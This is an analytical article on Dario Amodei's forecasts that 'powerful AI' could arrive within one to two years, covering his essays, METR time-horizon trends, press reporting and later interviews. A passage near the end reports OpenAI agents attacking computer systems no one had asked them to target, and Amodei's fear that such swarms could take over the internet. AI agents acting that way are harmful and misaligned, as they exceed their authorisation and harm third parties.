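# Dario Amodei's January 2026 estimate that powerful AI could be one to two years away

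## What Amodei means by powerful AI, and when he expected it before 2026

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company that he founded in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2023). Anthropic builds the Claude models, so his forecasts of AI progress are partly forecasts of his own company's products. In January 2026 he published an essay on the risks of AI, saying that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further off.

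*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, repeats the definition of powerful AI he wrote in October 2024. He had been giving dates in public since at least August 2023, though not always for the same capability.

### The definition

The definition comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the good that AI could do. Amodei wrote there that he dislikes the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence). By powerful AI he meant a model, probably similar in form to today's large language models, with six properties:

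1. It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give instructions to people, and it does all of it with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world".
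3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and works through them alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software and the physical world may hold it back.
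6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of them specially trained for particular jobs.

His summary of all this is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

This is a very high bar. The standard for remote work is harder to meet than the Nobel Prize comparison, which gets most of the attention. The Nobel comparison covers "most relevant fields", while the remote-work standard covers everything a person can do through a computer and compares the model with the best people alive at each thing. A model that proved famous theorems but ran a software project less well than the best human manager would fall short. So would a perfect remote worker that was too expensive to run in more than a few hundred copies. The definition does not require that firms have put the system to use. Diffusion, the spread of a capability through the economy, comes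 afterwards.

Amodei's wording is still open to interpretation. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make it testable. He inferred that powerful AI could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people now advance the field. It could also do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt considered automated AI research the easiest of these to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. He also noted an ambiguity that Amodei had not settled. "Powerful AI" might refer to a range of capability, with the forecast date marking the start of the range and the six properties describing its middle or top.

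### Scaling laws and time horizons

Amodei bases his dates on scaling laws, the observation that AI performance improves predictably as computing power, data and training grow. In a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he traced his belief in them to his first job in the field, at the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014. He said a speech-recognition network kept improving as he made it larger, gave it more data and trained it for longer. He later saw the same pattern in language, and he co-wrote the original scaling laws paper of 2020, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted.

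In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei illustrated the idea with round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. He guessed that better methods and hardware also cut the cost of reaching a given score about fourfold a year. In his example, that would add about 12 points a year even if spending stayed flat, and companies are spending far more each year.

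These laws do not by themselves give a date for powerful AI. They describe smooth improvement in a statistical average, the model's error in predicting the next word of a text. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that this average is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will learn arithmetic or programming, much as the weather on a particular day is harder to predict than its averages. Powerful AI is defined by a list of abilities, so to get from the laws to a year, Amodei has to add his own reading of how skilled each generation of models is in human terms.

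METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later produced a more direct measure of ability called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Time horizons had been growing exponentially, and Greenblatt extended the trend in the Redwood Research post to predict 16 hours at the end of 2026, or 3 hours at 80% reliability. Those figures are for software tasks whose results are easy to check, and he expected models to do substantially worse on the ordinary engineering work of an AI company. A model that fails half of its 16-hour tasks is far from one that can work alone for weeks at a level above the best humans. This gap was Greenblatt's main reason for giving powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%.

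### Forecasts from August 2023 to January 2025

Patel had asked when something "kind of human level" would arrive. Amodei answered that it depended on the threshold, and chose a model that seems "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talks to it for an hour or so. He said this "could happen in two or three years", which implies a date between August 2025 and August 2026. The main obstacle he saw was a deliberate slowdown for safety, either chosen by companies or imposed by governments.

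This forecast is about something much weaker than powerful AI, as Amodei told Patel. Such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change how the economy works. He explained that being better than the average person at every task doesn't help much in research, where the useful thing is to speed up the thousand best experts. Firms also need time to work out how to fit a new system into what they do. He called the timing of the later thresholds "murky", although he had guessed a little earlier in the conversation that all of them would come within a few years. The 2023 forecast and the later ones are about different capabilities, so comparing them doesn't show whether his dates slipped or held.

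Amodei first gave a date for AI with these six properties in October 2024, when he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that "there are also ways it could take much longer". He called the question of when "(or if)" it would arrive a huge topic in itself. Without defending the date, he asked readers to assume that powerful AI would come reasonably soon so that he could discuss the five to ten years after it.

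A month later Lex Fridman asked him when he expected AI that fit the essay's description, working at Nobel Prize level and alone for days or weeks. Amodei first said he was "not at all confident", and predicted that people would clip his answer to remove the caveats. He then extrapolated from recent progress, a method he called "totally unscientific". He said models had been at the level of a high school student two years before and an undergraduate one year before, and were now starting to reach PhD level. If you eyeball that rate, he said, "it does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027".

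Elsewhere in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he gave firmer evidence of rapid progress. The best score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software engineering problems, had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months. He also expected companies to keep increasing their spending, from models on the scale of $1 billion to plans for $100 billion computing clusters by 2027. But he said the trend could be stopped by a shortage of data, trouble building large enough clusters, or a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips. He did not give 2026 or 2027 as his own best guess. "I don't fully believe the straight line extrapolation," he said. He thought the most likely outcome was a "mild delay" relative to it, though he didn't know how long. He still thought powerful AI could take more than a hundred years, but he saw fewer and fewer ways that could happen.

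His prediction about the clips came true in the episode itself, which opens with an excerpt from this answer. The excerpt keeps the extrapolation to 2026 or 2027 and the remark about a hundred years, but leaves out his lack of confidence, the word "unscientific", the list of things that could go wrong and the mild delay.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei sounded more confident. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, he spoke of AI that surpasses "almost all humans at almost everything", which Windows Central's headline said could happen "within 3 years". He did not commit to a year, saying "I don't know if it'll be 2027". That month, The Decoder reported that he was "relatively confident" about the next two or three years, a period that ends between January 2027 and January 2028. His long-standing uncertainty about whether AI could surpass people at all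 remained, but it was "greatly reduced". The capability he described also differed slightly from his 2024 definition. Surpassing almost all humans is easier than surpassing the most capable ones, but "almost everything" covers more than remote work.

### From "could" to "we expect"

Later that month, Amodei's own wording became even firmer. In November he had treated some delay beyond 2026-2027 as the most likely outcome. But in his essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable models had just shaken the stock market, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He equated this with his countries of geniuses, so he seems to have meant powerful AI or something close to it.

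Even so, "most likely" could mean either that arrival in 2026 or 2027 is more probable than not, or only that no other two-year period is as probable. The second could be true even at a chance of 35%, if the rest were spread thinly over the following decades.

In February, after the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement with a less definite early date and, unusually, an outer limit. It said the country of geniuses would arrive "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The 2030 limit is the bolder claim, because "almost certainly" leaves perhaps a 5% chance of a later arrival, while "possibly" commits the company to very little.

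On March 6, Anthropic (2025) responded to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's request for comments on a national AI plan. Anthropic wrote in its submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and referred readers to *Machines of Loving Grace* for a fuller discussion. Its website summary of the submission gave a different wording: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic introduced this forecast with the words "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes" and the essay's title.

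Amodei had instead written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. If Anthropic wanted to cite him for an expectation, the DeepSeek essay would have been a much better source. The summary also left most of 2027 out of the period named in the submission.

The difference matters because "could, as early as" gives the earliest date the forecaster takes seriously, while "we expect" gives a date at or near the middle of the range. Most people would take "we expect" to mean a chance above one half. Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 25% by the end of 2027, and 50% only by 2031. That person can honestly say that it could come as early as 2026, but not that they expect it by early 2027. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, a forecaster who said "could" has little to explain, but one who said "we expect" was wrong about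 the most likely outcome and ought to revise the reasoning behind the forecast.

Greenblatt ran into this problem in the Redwood Research post when he tried to work out what odds Anthropic had in mind. He read "we expect" as more than 50% and "could" as perhaps more than 25%, and settled on about 50% for the sake of argument. By his reading, the forecast fails if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot do any of the three kinds of work he had listed.

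The submission's first page also makes an unhedged prediction: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The website's wording therefore can't be dismissed as a careless paraphrase of a cautious document. The administration's term ends in January 2029, so within a month Anthropic had brought its near-certain date forward from 2030 by one to two years. The Redwood Research post also reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the early 2027 forecast.

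The AI that Anthropic expected was also easier to achieve than the one Amodei had described. Both March texts list four properties where he had listed six, leaving out the millions of fast copies and their ability to work together. An intellect "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel Prize winners is now enough, and the system must be able to use a remote worker's tools but need not use them better than anyone alive. The submission keeps the phrase about a country of geniuses, but the website summary drops it. The summary therefore attributes to Amodei a firmer date than he gave in 2024, for a less demanding kind of AI.

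When Amodei returned to Davos in January 2026, the moderator also left out the word "possibly" when repeating his Paris forecast. According to the transcript published by A Letter a Day, the moderator reminded him that he had said "last year in Paris" that a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields would exist by 2026 or 2027, and asked whether he stood by it.

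## What the January 2026 essay says, and how it was reported

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026, the week after Davos. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but "could also be considerably further out". He commits to almost nothing in that sentence, but he is firmer in the surrounding paragraphs, and some press reports were firmer than the essay.

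Amodei introduced the estimate with "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace", but he was paraphrasing. Machines of Loving Grace, from October 2024, gave a year rather than an interval, "as early as 2026". One to two years is a fair paraphrase if counted from October 2024, but counted from January 2026 it means January 2027 to January 2028. His earliest date had therefore slipped by up to a year, which readers who trust "As I wrote" won't notice.

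### What he claims, and how confidently

A few paragraphs later, Amodei writes that the essay assumes "a decent chance" that powerful AI will arrive in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it will arrive within the next few, but not that it is "definitely coming in 1–2 years". He also writes that AI is contributing more to its own development and "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of models autonomously builds the next.

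Some of these claims could prove true and others false. If January 2028 passes without powerful AI, Amodei can fairly reply that he only gave it a decent chance, a phrase people use for perhaps 20% to 50%. He commits himself to much more when he gives a "very strong chance" for the next few years. That also limits what he can mean by "considerably further out", because he must think a long wait is unlikely. A model could also build its successor without being powerful AI, if it were superb at machine learning research but mediocre at biology or at managing people.

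Under the heading "Acknowledge uncertainty", Amodei warns that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine". In a footnote there (number 3), he adds that he has grown more confident that AI will surpass humans across the board, "but some uncertainty still remains". The same passage includes a broader disclaimer: "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." This is hard to reconcile with "a very strong chance", which is a statement of likelihood. The disclaimer makes more sense as a remark about the dangers he goes on to describe than about his dates.

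In footnote 7, Amodei separates the arrival of powerful AI "in a technical sense" from its effects on society, many of which may take a few years longer. He uses this distinction to reconcile his forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years with his forecast that AI "more capable than everyone" may exist in one or two. Anyone checking the powerful AI forecast therefore has to look at what the models can do, because an ordinary-looking job market in early 2028 would not refute it.

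The essay also mentions 2027 twice, but neither time as a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. One mention is in the definition that Amodei repeats from 2024, which gives 2027 as the year when computing clusters were projected to be large enough for millions of copies. The other is in a thought experiment that he uses to organise his list of risks. He asks the reader to suppose that a country of 50 million geniuses were to "materialize somewhere in the world in ~2027", and to imagine being the national security adviser who has to assess it. He chose a year inside his own early range, so the date isn't arbitrary.

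### The steady trend

Amodei saves a full defence of the dates for another essay and "very briefly" gives two reasons for them. The first is the steady improvement behind the scaling laws, which he sees in "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". He writes that three years earlier, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026, he says, it was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding over to it. "If the exponential continues", he concludes, it "cannot possibly" be more than a few years before AI surpasses people at essentially everything.

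Much depends on that "if", and Amodei calls the continuation "not certain", though he cites a decade-long record in its favour. Even if the curve continues, it gives no date by itself, just as the scaling laws don't. The essay also does not say what level on the curve would amount to powerful AI. The words "able to measure" leave out skills that nobody has a good test for, such as judging which research question deserves a year of work. Amodei partly answers this in another footnote, saying that models are "advancing fairly uniformly along every dimension", so their uneven strengths may not matter in the end.

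Amodei attaches only one measurement of this kind to the forecast, in footnote 6. METR had recently assessed that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's latest model, could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. This figure is a time horizon, so it can be extrapolated.

### From four hours to a working month

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR and chose one working month, 167 hours, as the milestone to forecast. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, once they have picked up the context of the job.

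Going from 4 hours to 167 hours is about a 42-fold increase, or 5.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes about 22 months from the essay, until November 2027, which is within Amodei's estimate of one to two years. If it doubles every seven months, it takes about 38 months, until March 2029.

METR's data support both rates, depending on where the trend line starts. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, just under seven months. Three days after the essay, METR (2026) released new estimates from a larger set of tasks:

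| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 4 to 167 hours | Date, counted from the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 35 months | End of 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 23 months | End of 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 16 months | May 2027 |

A four-month doubling time is therefore a reasonable reading of the recent data, but the recent trends rest on fewer models, and a reanalysis of METR's results gives another reason to doubt it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth. But on METR's figures, GPT-4 started at about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Opus 4.5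 reached 320, so nearly half of the doublings in between fell in that easier range, and all the doublings still needed are above it.

This might have meant that progress was about to slow, but there was no sign of that by the time of the essay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, already past the easy stretch. Opus 4.5 came nine months later, and its horizon implies a doubling time of less than four months. Two estimates with wide error bars are weak evidence of a trend, but they favour the faster rate.

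Uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon matters less. Four days before the essay, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the original paper's main authors gave the horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author couldn't say whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. That difference is less than one doubling, so it moves the date by four to six months. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction cut them by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

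The required reliability makes a much larger difference. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, Opus 4.5's time horizon was only 27 minutes. Reaching a working month from there would take 8.5 doublings, which is 34 months at the faster rate and 60 at the slower one.

Another problem with the extrapolation is that METR could not have confirmed a 167-hour horizon with its task suite even if a model had reached it. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, and only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends the same trend to a month and then to a 2,000-hour working year. It presents the dates as what follows if the trend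 continues, not as a forecast that AI will replace software products.

### Why a month-long horizon is not powerful AI

A one-month horizon would be long enough for the definition of powerful AI, which requires tasks of hours, days or weeks, but it falls short in other ways. Kwa and colleagues cautioned that they were forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a general AI that could do any month of human work.

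One shortfall is reliability, because a model that fails a task near its 50% horizon may well fail it again. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a month-long horizon might likewise be unable to do a large share of month-long tasks however often it tried, which would not count as "exceeding that of the most capable humans".

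METR's human baseline is also weaker than the one in Amodei's definition. Amodei compares powerful AI with the best people alive, while METR timed skilled professionals with about five years of experience who were new to the project. In an experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as its maintainers did. If that ratio held for longer work, a task that took a contractor 167 hours would take someone who knew the project between 9 and 33 hours. Some of Amodei's examples, such as proving an unsolved theorem, have no human completion time to compare with.

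METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR noted that none involves going back and forth with a person, although most months-long human projects need collaboration. The same methods gave similar time horizons for mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which the definition of powerful AI explicitly includes.

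METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at about the same pace. Both findings support Amodei's claim of a uniform rate of progress, but a skill that starts behind stays behind if it improves at the same rate. If visual computer use started 40 to 100 times behind software and improved at the same speed, it would reach the same level 5.3 to 6.6 doublings later. That is about two years at a four-month doubling time, and more than three at seven months. Powerful AI has to be better than humans at everything, so the software trend gives too early a date for it unless the weaker skills catch up.

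### The feedback loop

Amodei's second reason is that progress will probably be faster than the trend implies, because AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and is "already substantially accelerating" work on the next models. If AI's contribution keeps growing, each generation of models will take less time to develop than the one before.

Amodei gives no figure for the acceleration. On the day the essay came out, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column put AI's share of the programming behind Anthropic's products at 90%. In April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool Claude Code, as having said in late January that the share was "pretty much 100%". But these percentages don't measure how much faster AI makes the work. If writing code had taken 40% of the work of building a model, and AI made that part instantaneous, the whole job would go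 only about 1.7 times as fast. The rest, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run, would take as long as before. Amodei makes a similar point in a footnote, saying that writing all of the code and doing a software engineer's whole job "are very different things".

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. A survey that small is weak evidence, and a forecast for 2027 or 2028 could not be proved wrong so soon. Still, on Amodei's early dates, AI would have to go from not replacing a junior researcher to replacing the whole research team within two years.

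Other people at AI companies gave similar dates. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher in 2028, and that an Anthropic co-founder expected a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI improve itself recursively. Both have a commercial interest in AI, but they also see unreleased models.

How much a loop would shorten the path to powerful AI is very uncertain. The measured trend already includes whatever help AI gave researchers up to 2026, so only additional help would make it steeper. In its January note, METR accepted that there is a good argument for horizons eventually growing faster than exponentially, and pointed to a well-known forecasting model in which one assumption about the size of this effect can move the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Amodei's "may be only 1–2 years" is a judgement from inside Anthropic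 about a quantity that outsiders could hardly measure. He says as much when he writes that he can "feel the pace of progress".

### How the press reported it

None of the four news reports compared here passed on "considerably further out". They differ in how much of the remaining caution they kept.

Semafor wrote that powerful AI "could be two years away", which keeps the "could". But its next sentence had Amodei saying that, judging by current improvements, AI will soon be better than humans at essentially everything, and omitted his condition that the exponential continues. Axios went further, turning a decent chance into an expectation by attributing to him a "strong belief that within a year or two, we will face" the country of geniuses. It also called the technology "super-human intelligence", which is defensible for AI that outperforms the most capable people, though many readers will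 take it to mean something far beyond them. The Axios column did quote the sentence about the exponential with its "if" intact.

Fortune published two articles with different forecasts on January 27, less than an hour apart. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, wrote that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years", which is close to the original but leaves out half of it. The headline, however, turned a thought experiment into a prediction that every AI cluster "will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". In the other article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) wrote that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Kahn thought this might be Amodei's most explicit prediction yet, but it was more cautious than his essay on DeepSeek a year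 earlier, in which he called 2026–2027 the most likely time. Kahn did report footnote 7's point that the technology would take longer to spread through society.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the sentence more carefully, quoting both halves in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and pointing out that Amodei had written "could" and not "probably will be". Mowshowitz put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at less than 10%, but agreed that the chance was high enough to justify preparing. He thought Amodei had been less careful in other settings, including during the previous two weeks. He also worried that if 2027 ended without powerful AI, people would remember the estimate as a stupid prediction.

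## How he explained and repeated the estimate later in 2026

In February 2026, a few weeks after the essay came out, Amodei put numbers on the estimate in a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why he thought powerful AI was one year away and not ten. Amodei put the chance of getting it within ten years at 90%. He also had "a hunch", which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, "maybe more like one to three".

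He didn't say whether he meant an even chance by February 2028 or by February 2029, and the earlier date would be a bolder forecast. Either fits the essay's "decent chance", though an even chance is at the top of what people usually mean by those words. He also told Patel that he had very high conviction that powerful AI would come "within a few years", so he probably puts most of the remaining chance soon after 2028 and a small part in the 2030s.

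Amodei gave different figures for his confidence in the ten-year claim during the conversation. He first put it at 90%, assigning 5% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan or turmoil inside several AI companies, and 5% to a technical doubt. Later he described his confidence in the same claim as "99%, 95%", which leaves only 1% to 5% for both doubts together. He was making up the numbers as he talked, and the difference between them matters little.

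### Tasks that nobody can easily check

Amodei's technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was much surer about verifiable tasks. In coding, where tests can show whether a program works, he expected models to do whole jobs in one or two years.

Checking matters because of how companies now train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later phase, it attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. This is easy to arrange if a computer can mark the answer. Amodei told Patel that the scaling pattern also holds for reinforcement learning, with scores rising by about the same amount each time a company multiplies the training time by a given factor. He said Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks, not only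 mathematics contests.

Patel thought the emphasis on checking suggested that models had not really learned to generalise, since people get better both at tasks that can be checked and at tasks that can't. Amodei replied that models already carry skills over from the first kind of task to the second, and that this was why he was "almost sure". He compared this with early language models, where GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did badly on other text, but GPT-2 learned from text across the internet and began to generalise. He expects the same to happen as companies widen the range of tasks in reinforcement learning.

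Pre-training is a good precedent, but it doesn't quite cover tasks that are hard to verify. In pre-training, the correct next word is already on the page, even in a novel, so companies only needed more text to broaden it. Rewarding a model for writing a good novel requires someone to judge the result, and human ratings are slower and less reliable than a test. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes writing extremely good novels and covers most of the sciences, so a model that mastered only verifiable tasks would not meet it. Five per cent seems low for a doubt that affects so much of the definition.

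### Learning on the job

Patel raised a more practical worry, about video editors. His human editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and they are far more useful after six months than on the first day. A language model might do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript, but he could not help it improve as he would a person. Amodei gave his 50/50 hunch when asked how soon Patel would be as happy with an AI editor as with a human who had worked for him for six months. Amodei thought that would come with the country of geniuses.

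Amodei doubted that models need to learn as employees do. They start out knowing far more than any one person, and they can also learn from their context, the material available to them as they work. A million tokens (fragments of text) of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that this prior knowledge and learning from context "may just be enough", and saw a good chance that someone would also solve lasting on-the-job learning within a year or two. His evidence was coding, where he rarely hears the complaint that Claude hasn't worked at a company for a year, because it can read the whole codebase.

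Patel answered that coding is unusual in this respect because the codebase is a written record of the job, which most work lacks. He also said that context lengths had hardly grown for about two years, and that people report worse results when models use very long ones. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem.

By Amodei's own figures, a million tokens is one or two weeks of reading, so six months is roughly 13 to 26 million, and reading is only part of what an editor takes in. Outside software, Patel's argument is stronger than Amodei's. The definition of powerful AI doesn't mention learning on the job, but it requires more skill than the best people have at any remote work, and the best editor for a programme is usually someone who knows it well.

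### Where are the gains?

Patel asked where the "renaissance of software" was if AI was making programmers so much faster. He cited a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. He also argued that if better coding models helped a company build its next model, the leader ought to pull away, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept overtaking one another.

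Amodei said that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous", and that a company under such commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. This was a weak answer to a study whose participants had fooled themselves. He gave a better one when he guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall work by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. An effect that small wouldn't yet produce a lasting lead, and rivals were using Claude too.

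The January essay had said that AI was "already substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress, and a 20% speedup is a modest reading of that phrase. It would shorten 24 months of development to 20. So when he gave his odds, the feedback loop was bringing powerful AI only slightly closer, and his forecast rested on the older trend and his expectation that the loop would grow.

He updated the figure in June, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. He put the gain at 20 to 30%, up from 10 to 15% a year before. These figures are impressions rather than measurements, and his accounts differ. In February he had also described a rising gain, but he remembered it as about 5% in the summer of 2025.

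### Why not buy more computers?

Patel's strongest objection was that if Anthropic really expected a country of geniuses by early 2027, it should have wanted the largest datacenters it could get, since the geniuses' work would be worth trillions of dollars. Yet Amodei had been presenting the company as more careful about computing power than its competitors.

Amodei answered with a sum. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Starting from $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026, the same growth would reach $100 billion by the end of that year and $1 trillion a year later. But datacenters take a year or two to build or reserve, so he would have to commit to the spending long before he saw the revenue. If he ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027 and took in even $800 billion,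 he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. His other cases are much worse:

| Revenue growth from $10 billion | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | All of it |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | A quarter |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100 billion | A tenth |

He blamed most of this uncertainty on diffusion. The models might be ready in one to two years, but the trillions could follow one, two or even five years later, because large companies have to get new software past lawyers, security reviews and layers of management. Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for what models can't yet do. He argued that an AI worker should be easier to hire than a person, because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. If established firms were slow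 to hire the geniuses, he added, the geniuses could start their own firms or do AI research.

Amodei replied that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of computing power by mid-2027 at any price. He also said that research has diminishing returns, so spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion adds less progress than the extra money suggests. And he argued that the industry as a whole is building roughly what Patel said a believer would build. He estimated that it would build 10–15 gigawatts in 2026, tripling each year to about 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a gigawatt, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year.

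But diffusion doesn't explain all of the caution, because one of his own examples involved a delay in the technology itself. He imagined buying datacenters for a country of geniuses in mid-2027 and getting it a year later. "You go bankrupt," he said. Minutes earlier he had claimed "pretty strong confidence that it won't be off by much" on the technical side. But in the same answer he said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, which is a large error for anyone making that purchase.

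The spending fits the 50/50 hunch well, because a company wouldn't risk bankruptcy on even odds, even for a payoff it thought was worth trillions. It fits much less well with Anthropic's earlier "we expect" early 2027, which suggests the company was less confident than that sentence implied. But the spending would also fit a 20% chance, because at either probability a sensible buyer would choose a middle amount to limit the risks of both bankruptcy and a shortage of computers.

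By June demand had exceeded Anthropic's plan. Amodei told Bloomberg that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a rate of about 80-fold a year. He denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing power, saying it had planned for tenfold growth, though in February he had told Patel that its purchases would not "capture the full 10x a year". Either way, revenue jumped without powerful AI, so Anthropic's orders for computers follow its sales at least as much as Amodei's views on powerful AI.

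Amodei also told Patel that he found it hard to see how AI could fail to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In his slow case, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028 and takes two more years to reach that revenue.

### From forecasting to slowing down

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer", "we are likely to ..." powerful AI. "Likely" is stronger than 50/50, but the condition partly offsets this, because he had always allowed that the trend might stop. Five months after the January essay, he still put powerful AI a year or two away. That delay is too short to count against such a vague estimate, though the estimate would stop being a forecast if he repeated it unchanged for long enough.

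His tone changed in September, when he called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to improve its models more slowly. PBS News reported the call on September 12 in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026). Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, the feedback loop he had put at 15–20% in February.

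His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" would greatly reduce the danger, which only makes sense if he thinks those levels are close. His remark that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years" also hints at this. In 2024 he had used about the same span for what would happen *after* powerful AI arrived, and now he was counting it from the present. The phrasing may be loose, but it is consistent with powerful AI arriving very soon.

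That weekend he also appeared in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"*. CBS summarized part of the interview as Amodei saying he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress. In February he had told Patel that the exponential had gone "about as I expected", give or take a year or two. Both can be true if the summer surprised him. But a forecaster who finds progress much faster than expected would normally bring the date forward, and a new estimate of 50% for a particular year would have been more useful than the word "drastically".

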